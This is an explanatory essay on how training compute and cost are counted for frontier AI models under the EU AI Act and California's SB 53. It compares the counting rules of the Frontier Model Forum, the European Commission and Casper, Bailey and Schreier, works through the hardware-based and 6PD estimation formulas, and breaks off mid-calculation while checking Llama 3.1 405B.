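# Accounting reports and auditable justifications for the compute and cost of training frontier AI

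## Why regulators count training compute and cost

Compute accounting means recording how much computation and money a developer spends on making an AI model. The European Union and California both impose duties on a developer once the computation used to make a model passes a fixed threshold, and a developer who stays below it avoids most of them. The developer does the counting itself and sets out the results activity by activity in an accounting report. An auditable justification explains whatever the developer left out or estimated, with evidence that an independent person can check.

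### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Developers start by gathering and filtering text, code and images, and they often add synthetic data generated by an existing model.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) explains that this gives the model the ability to write natural language. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, to improve its reasoning or to stop it from helping with malicious requests. They also test its abilities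 and check for dangerous behaviour. All these steps use computing power, and so do failed experiments.

Regulators measure training compute as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand A100s a year, and longer in practice, because real workloads do not reach a chip's peak speed.

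Development cost is harder to measure because it depends heavily on which expenses are counted. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed that a developer could rent an Nvidia H100 GPU for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Their estimates cover only the final pretraining run and exclude staff and all other computing.

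California's legislature tried a different definition in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill, describes a test of more than 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million when the developer prices them at the "average market price of cloud compute at the start of training". Under that rule, a company that owns its data centre and one that rents would report the same cost for the same run, whatever each had paid, and that cost would not include salaries.

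### Why lawmakers chose these numbers

Lawmakers would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can do that before the model exists, so they use training compute as a stand-in. The case for compute rests mainly on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, which tends to increase their potential for harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and leave the choice of safety measures to later tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion.

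Training compute has practical advantages over measures that track risk more closely. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate their total compute before training starts, which allows a law to apply from that point. Developers also can't easily reduce the total without making the model worse, whereas they could tune a model to score badly on a particular test. Outsiders can check the total to some extent, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without needing to see the customer's data or code.

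Compute thresholds also spare small developers. Few organisations can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level exempts start-ups and university groups. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text consolidated to 27 July 2026) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act then classifies the model as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

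SB 53, the narrower law that California passed after the veto, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes a finding that the state should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The heavier duties therefore fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department is to favor definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

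How well training compute still predicts a model's ability is disputed, and recent evidence suggests it has become a weaker guide. According to an article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, changed the relationship between compute and ability. On a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% in its high-effort setting, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from, scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thinks the same amount of additional pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

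Distillation causes a related difficulty. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most rules count only the student's run, although much of what the student learns comes from compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI still defends compute as a way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the largest budgets. That seems right, but deciding which models to scrutinize is a more modest task than predicting what a model can do.

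The thresholds are also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, but as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### Two honest developers

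A compute threshold is only as reliable as the count of operations compared against it. Suppose two companies in California make equally capable models in exactly the same way. Each uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data with an older model of its own. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are possible. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

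| Activity | Operations | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^25 | Counts it | Counts it |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | Counts it | Counts it |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Leaves it out | Counts it |
| Reported total | | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

SB 53 requires developers to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in their compute total. It does not mention generating synthetic data. Developer A treats the list as complete and reports a total below the threshold. Developer B reads "include" as allowing other items, adds the compute used to generate its synthetic data, and becomes a frontier developer that must publish reports. Neither has lied, but someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that B had built the bigger model.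 The disagreement is visible only in the third row of the table.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers of general-purpose models to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discard. But it accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For a model whose true total is exactly 10^25 FLOP, one provider could honestly record 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another 1.1 × 10^25.

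### Compute accounting before 2025

The idea of counting training compute predates the regulatory thresholds. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how developers could make claims that other people could test, and used compute as one example, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by dozens of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Research papers often stated how much compute the developers had used, but without a standard method the figures were hard to compare, even when the developers wanted to be open. Different chips, different levels of arithmetic precision and the reuse of older models all made the total harder to calculate consistently.

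Brundage and colleagues recommended a trial in which one or more laboratories would account for a single project in as much detail as they could, then report whether others could do the same. They were unsure that a standard was feasible and warned that the trial would cost money without a clear measure of success. But they noted that if a company had far more computing power available than it reported using on a project, an auditor could ask where the rest had gone.

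CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that compute had no equivalent of the generally accepted accounting principles that let investors compare companies' finances. Large companies had built their own tracking systems and cloud providers offered theirs, but the records might not match even between two divisions of one firm. CSET called on standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to start work with the companies that already had internal systems. Official standards have been slow to arrive in Europe as well. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

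The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, filled part of the gap with its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which offered developers a short set of counting rules. The brief proposes counting all operations equally regardless of precision, accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and leaving out versions of a model that the developer discards. It excludes discarded versions because information from them does not explicitly enter the final model. That is a defensible view of what makes a model capable, but the resulting total does not include all the compute a project used.

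Heim and Koessler noted in the same year that no standardised method yet existed, and suggested following the Forum's guidance. They did not think the fine detail critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between Developer A and Developer B closes in under two months. This argument works for the leading companies, which will soon be far above any fixed threshold, but not for models that stay close to one. There will be more such models if tens of them are approaching the EU's threshold.

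Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. That reason is weaker now because, according to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and could soon make up most of the total.

### The 2025 principles

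*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) considers what a standard should require. It identifies only one earlier set of public guidelines, the Forum's, and describes the Forum as a collaboration between major technology companies that "represents industry interests". Casper, Bailey and Schreier are affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford University and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI and that funded the work. The Forum represents companies that strict counting would burden, and the alternative is backed by an organisation that wants those companies regulated, so both proposals need judging on their merits.

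By development the three authors mean work on data, training, testing and scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. They leave out labour, day-to-day operations and the purchase of hardware. Their seven principles include these:

- Count all the cost and compute that a project expends.
- Exclude the cost and compute behind open resources that already existed.
- Exclude activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society.
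- Allow reasonable estimates.
- Require itemised accounting reports.

These are principles for whoever writes a standard, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier leave the concrete rules to later work. They agree with the Forum that some approximation is acceptable, but the two differ on what to count. On a plain reading, "all" the compute a project expends would include the discarded versions that the Forum leaves out. The exclusion for work on societal risk clearly exists because a developer near a threshold could otherwise avoid legal trouble by doing less safety testing. But it also gives every developer a reason to describe its work as safety work, so a regulator would need a way to check whether the description is true.

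The European Commission took a middle course in the guidelines it issued five months later. It asked providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but let them leave out both the training of a teacher model used in distillation and failed experiments that only taught the staff something.

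## Which activities belong in the count

Every published rule for measuring training compute includes pretraining. Developers and regulators disagree about whether to count related work, such as generating training data, training a teacher model and running unsuccessful experiments. In some projects, this work uses several times as much compute as training the model itself, so the choice of rule can affect the total more than arithmetic errors do.

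### Three sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum's brief counts the computation that went into the finished model, so it omits discarded versions. It also defines what counts as one model. If a developer trains several networks separately, joins them and then trains the result, they count as one model and the developer adds up all the computation. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models, each with its own total, even if customers always use them together.

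The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute differently for two tests. The first test is whether a developer has a general-purpose model. The usual sign is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The second test, for systemic risk, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and counts cumulative compute, which also includes work such as generating synthetic data. The 10^23 figure was still in place in July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

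Casper, Bailey and Schreier take the whole project as their unit, less their exclusions for open resources and for work on societal risk.

The table compares the three, using the Commission's broader definition. Where a text has no specific rule for an activity, the entry either notes this or gives a plain reading of the general rule.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
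|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning | In | In | In |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No rule | In | In |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Out | In, unless the teacher was already open |
| Training a reward model | No rule | Out | In |
| Discarded training branches | Out | Out if they only taught the staff something | In |
| Exploratory research | No rule | Out if it only taught the staff something | In if it belongs to the project; general research is a grey area |
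| Recomputation to save memory | Out | Out | No specific rule; "all" would include it |
| Evaluations | No rule | Out if purely diagnostic | In, unless they serve only to reduce societal risk |
| Open resources | No rule | Public synthetic data out; reused model weights in | Out, except the developer's own releases from the last six months |

The Forum's column has the most gaps. Casper, Bailey and Schreier say the Forum excludes open resources, but its brief contains no such rule. A developer who follows the brief has to decide alone how to treat synthetic data or a teacher model.

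The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation from the count, and it is the only technical item on which they clearly agree. During training, the backward pass used to adjust a network's parameters requires intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. This adds operations without improving the model.

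### Data and feedback from other models

In the Commission's example of its rule on discarded synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

Researchers often count less than this. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) omits unused generations, evaluation, recomputation and work lost when a run restarts from its compute estimates. That is reasonable for comparing experiments within one paper, but a developer could not use this method in a report under the EU rules. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, plots the model's compute against that of its rivals. The figure for its own model covers pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning. The rivals'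 figures come from public reports that cover different stages, and one of them covers only a stage of training on code.

Leaving out the compute used to generate training data can make a total far too low. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, generated its training data by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move. Training the network on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

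The study proposes two questions for deciding such cases:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs that depend on the state of the model at that point in training?

Computation counts toward the total if it passes either test. AlphaGo Zero's games pass the second, since they reflected what the program could do at the time and would be worth much less for training anything else. Most synthetic text fails both. A developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model, so Erben and colleagues would treat it like a dataset that people wrote and leave out the compute used to make it. They acknowledge a legal obstacle: recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission followed the recital.

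A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, which trains that model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute for training a reward model but makes no such exception for running one. Under its general rule, the scoring belongs in the total because the scores shape what the model being trained learns. At least one developer has read the rules that way. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that applies the EU annex stage by stage, describes setting aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips throughout each reinforcement-learning stage for a language model to judge the answers, and counts them as a separate block of hardware.

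Epoch AI thinks training reward models is too important to ignore. A developer may need to generate millions of answers to build a good reward model, and the quality of the model's scores largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

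### The distillation loophole

Distillation raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In the classic version, the developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's logits, the scores that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Logits carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. DistilBERT, released in 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. Large developers now distil routinely, and Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth.

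A full account of distillation would cover training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs the student learns from. Researchers tend to count running the teacher but not training it. The compute formula in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), for example, includes the teacher's scoring of every training sequence but omits the teacher's own training.

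This creates a loophole. A developer can train a very large model, keep it internal, and use it to teach a smaller model whose own training run falls below the threshold. The developer can then sell the smaller model, which has much of the larger one's ability, while reporting almost none of the compute that produced that ability.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose closing the loophole by counting the teacher model's compute. In the current version of their paper, they say the European Commission's draft guidelines do the same. They cite the Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice that opened a consultation on the draft in April 2025. The draft itself is *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose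 models.

The draft does not support the credit very well. It never mentions distillation or teacher models. It covers activities that form part of training or are "directly feeding into the training of the model", and its only example of the latter is generating synthetic data. Someone could argue that training a teacher feeds directly into training its student. But the AI Office also excluded activities that take place before the large pretraining run, and a developer will often have trained the teacher by then. The draft did count earlier training where a developer merged several models or reused existing parameters, which may be what Casper, Bailey and Schreier had in mind.

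The draft was unclear, but the final text does not require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher. It lists training "parent model(s) used in distillation" among the activities they need not include. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes the examples of excluded activities as one of the final version's clarifications.

Some lawyers disagree. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the compute for a distilled model includes the compute used for the original. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, but another passage in the guidelines may explain it. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a developer may use while building a model, and it treats everything the developer does after the large pretraining run as part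 of the same model's lifecycle. A distilled model could then count as a later form of the original and inherit its legal status. The argument is weaker if the distilled model has a large pretraining run of its own, because the Commission also says that a model's lifecycle begins with such a run.

Regulators have other ways to reach a distilled model. A teacher above 10^25 FLOP itself meets the test for systemic risk, and a developer who sells access to it must notify the Commission. Keeping the teacher in-house may not fully exempt it. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission can also designate the student as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities,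 whatever its compute. These powers work only if the regulator knows about the teacher or suspects something about the student, and a report limited to the student's own compute would not help with that.

The EU rules also count compute inconsistently when a developer builds one model (the student) from another (the teacher). Under the annex, the student's total includes all the compute behind the teacher's weights (the parameters that training produced) if the student starts from those weights, but none of the compute used to train the teacher if the student learns to imitate its outputs. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to choose imitation even where starting from the weights would be simpler.

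### Open resources

Developers build on much public material, including datasets, software and models with downloadable weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose exempting this material, which is sensible for practical reasons. The developer did not pay for the compute used to produce it, competitors can use the same material, and the developer often cannot find out how much compute went into a public dataset.

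The exception covers resources that the developer itself released within the previous six months. Without it, a company could publish a teacher model one day, begin distilling from it the next, and leave the teacher's compute out of the total. Six months is an arbitrary period, and a developer could wait it out. But the delay would hurt the company in a field that moves this fast, and its rivals could use the teacher in the meantime.

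The Commission treats public synthetic data similarly, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. This rule has no equivalent of the six-month exception. Read literally, the annex would let a developer generate a large synthetic dataset, publish it, train on it, and leave out the compute used to generate it.

The EU rules are stricter for models built on open weights. If a developer takes a published model that needed 9 × 10^24 operations and trains it with another 4 × 10^24, the cumulative total on the wording of the annex is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the open-resource exemption, the total is 4 × 10^24, provided that the published model came from someone else or is more than six months old. The Commission softens the EU rule with a separate test for companies that modify other people's models. Orrick explains that these companies generally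 become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. The developer in this example used 44%, which is above that limit.

Neither approach is obviously right. Regulators who want to know what a model can do have good reason to count the compute used to train open weights it builds on, since those weights contribute the same whoever paid for them. But counting it could also subject small companies to rules meant to spare them, because anyone with modest resources can download a very large model.

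### Discarded runs and general research

Experiments can use more compute than training the final model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind Moshi, a speech model. Training the final models took less than 4% of the total. Designing the architecture and tuning the training settings took 71%, including work in directions that the team later abandoned. A report that covered only the final training would have left out more than 96% of the compute. Moshi was a research project trying something new, and a frontier developer with a very large final run may well spend a smaller share on experiments.

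Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum on discarded branches. They regard failed experiments as contributions to the field's general knowledge, much like the earlier published work that every developer draws on. This argument has some merit for a test of an idea that did not work. It is less convincing when a developer trains five full-size versions of a model and releases the best one, because the developer used the other four to decide which version to keep, and the released model is better as a result.

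The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data, where the 90 rejected samples count because the developer needed them to find the other ten. For experiments, however, it lets developers leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", including a failed attempt at generating synthetic data if they discard all the results. A developer who trains five versions and keeps one could argue for counting or excluding the other four.

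The reference to humans also makes automated tuning hard to classify. Developers often use software to search for good training settings, such as how quickly training adjusts the model's parameters. The AI Office's draft explicitly excluded this tuning, along with prototypes and small test runs, but the final list does not mention tuning. If a program runs a thousand small experiments and passes the best settings straight to the final run, it is unclear whether any human has learnt a lesson from them.

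General research is also the weakest point in the project-wide approach. If a team develops a more efficient training method and the company uses it in its next four models, the work benefits all four projects without belonging to any one of them. Counting the full compute toward each model would make the totals look absurd, but leaving it out would reward a company for moving experiments from its projects into a general research department. Any formula for splitting it among the models would be open to argument. Casper, Bailey and Schreier leave general research as a grey area, and it is hard to see a principle that would settle it. A fixed rule about when a project begins would at least let companies apply the same boundary.

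### One project, two totals

A hypothetical project shows how much the rules can differ. A company trains a large teacher model and keeps it in-house. It uses the teacher to generate a private dataset, which helps train a smaller student model. It also abandons several branches, trains reward models for the reinforcement learning, and hires a red team, a group that attacks the model to find dangerous behaviour. The company sells only the student. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 units.

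| Activity | Compute used | Counted under the EU annex | Counted by Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In-house teacher | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Discarded branches | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reward models | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Red-teaming | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53.4 | 8 | 53.3 |

The EU rules give a total of 8, which keeps the student under the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles give about 53, more than five times the threshold. The Forum's brief would give 7, or 8 if the company chose to include the synthetic data. Each total comes from honestly applying a published rule to the same project. The student would be exempt under California's threshold of 100 units whichever total was used.

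The teacher accounts for most of the difference, but the project-wide total would exceed the EU threshold even without it because of the discarded branches. The total would be about 13 if the company had used another developer's open model as the teacher, or if it had published its own teacher seven months earlier. If it had published the teacher five months earlier, the total would be 53 again. Reward models and red-teaming together make up less than 1% of the compute, so they make no difference here under any rule and would matter only to a developer almost exactly at the threshold.

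Red-teaming counts as zero in the last column only if the company shows that the work served solely to reduce risk. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting any safety techniques used in training, because these often also make a model more capable.

### The case for counting less

The total of 8 is easier to work out than the total of 53, because the company needs only the records of a few training stages and doesn't have to decide which experiments belonged to the project. The rules are also easier to apply before training starts, when the law requires an answer. Erben and colleagues go further and would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asked about them. They want monitoring to focus on the largest uses of compute, and they warn that heavier verification could impose substantial costs on developers.

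Attribution is harder because nobody knows how to measure how much of a student model's ability came from its teacher, or how to convert that share into operations. The data may also come from models whose training compute is secret. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, contains responses from 17 models, many of them closed, so a developer who trains on it could not add up the compute behind those models even if a rule required it. Erben and colleagues also worry about fairness between a company that generates its own data and one that buys the same data from a supplier.

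Including a teacher's training compute in each student's total can also lead to double counting. If the company in the example used its teacher for five students, each student's total would include the full 40 units, and the five reports together would show 200 units of teacher training when the company had used 40. Merged models raise a similar difficulty. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one, should count as 10^26 FLOP when the merged model may be little better than its best component. By default, they would count only the compute of the largest component, but they admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission chose to add the compute of all the components.

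These objections are weaker against counting an in-house teacher than against counting everything. A company that trained its own teacher has the records, so the UltraFeedback problem does not arise. For models that belong to someone else, a rule could accept an estimate with a documented method, as the AI Office's draft proposed for synthetic data. A threshold also does not require anyone to divide up credit for a model's abilities. For example, every rule counts the second half of pretraining, although nobody can say how much of a model's skill came from it.

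A threshold applies to one model at a time, and each student depended on the full 40 units. Double counting would be a serious flaw if regulators added the totals to find out how much compute a company had used. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would correct that sum, but it would also let a developer lower each student's total by training more students.

Epoch AI objects to narrow counts mainly because they cover a shrinking part of what makes models capable. It does not claim to have a replacement, and it says researchers still poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to ability. Its own published estimates add up pretraining and post-training but leave out extras such as synthetic data generation. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI finds the narrow count the practical one to use when working from outside a company.

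Supporters of a wide count should acknowledge that it will catch some harmless models. Any student of the 40-unit teacher would exceed the EU threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone and much weaker than the models the law was written for. The Act already lets a developer over the threshold present evidence, such as test results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can then release the developer from the extra duties. The developer has to make the case, and it has the information to do so. By contrast, when a narrow count misses a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to raise the matter, and the regulator has to discover the mistake without being told that the teacher exists.

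## Calculating compute and cost, and reading published figures

After deciding which activities to count, a developer has to calculate a figure for each one. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the chips used and how long they ran, and the other on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers can choose either, or use a method of their own. If a developer publishes enough information for both estimates, an outsider can check one against the other.

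### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieved. Developers often publish the product of N and L as GPU-hours.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with one billion parameters, which it calls Model H. According to the model card, a fact sheet from the developer, training took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that utilisation was 50%:

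370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, which looks like a small slip.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to determine, partly because engineers measure it against different peaks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, describes a run in which each H100 averaged 558 trillion operations per second. That is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak and 70% of 794.5 trillion, an estimate of the fastest speed an H100 can reach in practice. A developer who multiplied Nvidia's peak by 70% would overstate the compute by 24%. Multiplying the practical peak by 56% would understate it by 20%, which would benefit a developer near a threshold.

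The term "utilisation" is also ambiguous. Common monitoring software reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip is running at less than half its peak speed. A true measure of speed may still include recomputation, which the Commission lets developers leave out. The figure that fits the EU rules is model FLOPs utilisation, which counts only the operations the model requires.

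Compute is harder to calculate when a developer uses several types of chip. Anthropic, for instance, uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, with software that assigns each job to suitable hardware, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). For mixed hardware, the Commission suggests using a weighted average of the chips' peak speeds. This works if every type of chip has the same utilisation, but can give the wrong result otherwise. For example, if a developer has 1,000 fast chips at 40% utilisation and 1,000 chips with half the peak speed at 20%, averaging the speeds and the utilisation separately makes the total 10% too low. Calculating the compute for each type of chip and adding the results avoids this error.

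### Estimating from the model

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models, a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or four.

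The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a little below the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

The formula needs no information about chips, so anyone who knows the two inputs will get the same answer. The Commission's Model E has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, reports the same result for Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with the same parameter and token counts.

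Model H shows how much the two methods' results can differ. It has one billion parameters, and the Commission puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^23 operations. By the short formula, using that much compute would take about 110 trillion training tokens, but none of the annex's other language models trained on more than 36 trillion. The Commission doesn't name Model H, but it may be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size. *UberWeb* estimates that model's training compute at 5.4 × 10^22, from 9 trillion tokens. If the two are the same model, the Commission's figure is about 12 times as high, and only the Commission's figure is above 10^23.

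A gap like this can have innocent explanations. Utilisation could have been far below the assumed 50%, or the GPU-hours could include other work, such as running a teacher model. But the Commission used this example, among others, to justify the 10^23 figure, and it had to guess the example's most important number.

### Where the short formula needs care

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The Commission's Model G made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens of data, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a result 164 times too low.

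The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these, *UberWeb* uses the number of active parameters per token. Which parameter count is used can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the total count gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the active count gives 2.4 × 10^24, and only the latter is a sensible estimate. The Commission limits its formula to some large dense models but defines P as the total number of parameters, so a careless reader could wrongly apply it to a mixture-of-experts model.

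Long inputs cause the opposite error. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each token also draws on the tokens before it through a process called attention. The short formula leaves this work out. For a model of standard proportions, attention adds roughly this fraction to the total:

context length ÷ (12 × model width)

Context length is the number of tokens in one input, and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token.

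The European Commission mentions this limit in a footnote but seems to state it incorrectly. It considers the formula safe when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the context length. Every serious language model passes that test. A model with 600 million parameters would pass it with an input of a billion tokens, even though attention would then account for almost all the computation. One twelfth of the context length should instead be compared with the model's width, which is usually a few thousand.

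The factor of six applies only to training. When a model generates text, it runs only forward passes, so the usual estimate is two operations per parameter per token. Developers need this estimate to count the compute used to generate synthetic data and the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning.

### Checking Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of these methods because the company disclosed so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The short formula gives 3.79 × 10^25.

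This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta probably used the same formula. If so, an outsider who repeats the calculation checks only the multiplication and would not detect an error in the token count.

The hardware figures offer a more independent test. The Llama Team lists three configurations used during pretraining:

| Number of H100 chips | Tokens per input | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
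|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

At these speeds, 3.79 × 10^25 operations would take between 24 and 28 million GPU-hours. But in one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions to training, 419 of them unexpected and most of those caused by faulty hardware. Meta says useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If up to 10% of the time was lost, Meta should have recorded between about 24 and 31 million GPU-hours for this run.

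An auditor with access to those records could work backwards by dividing the reported compute by what the chips would have done at full speed:

implied utilisation = C ÷ (GPU-hours × 3,600 × H)

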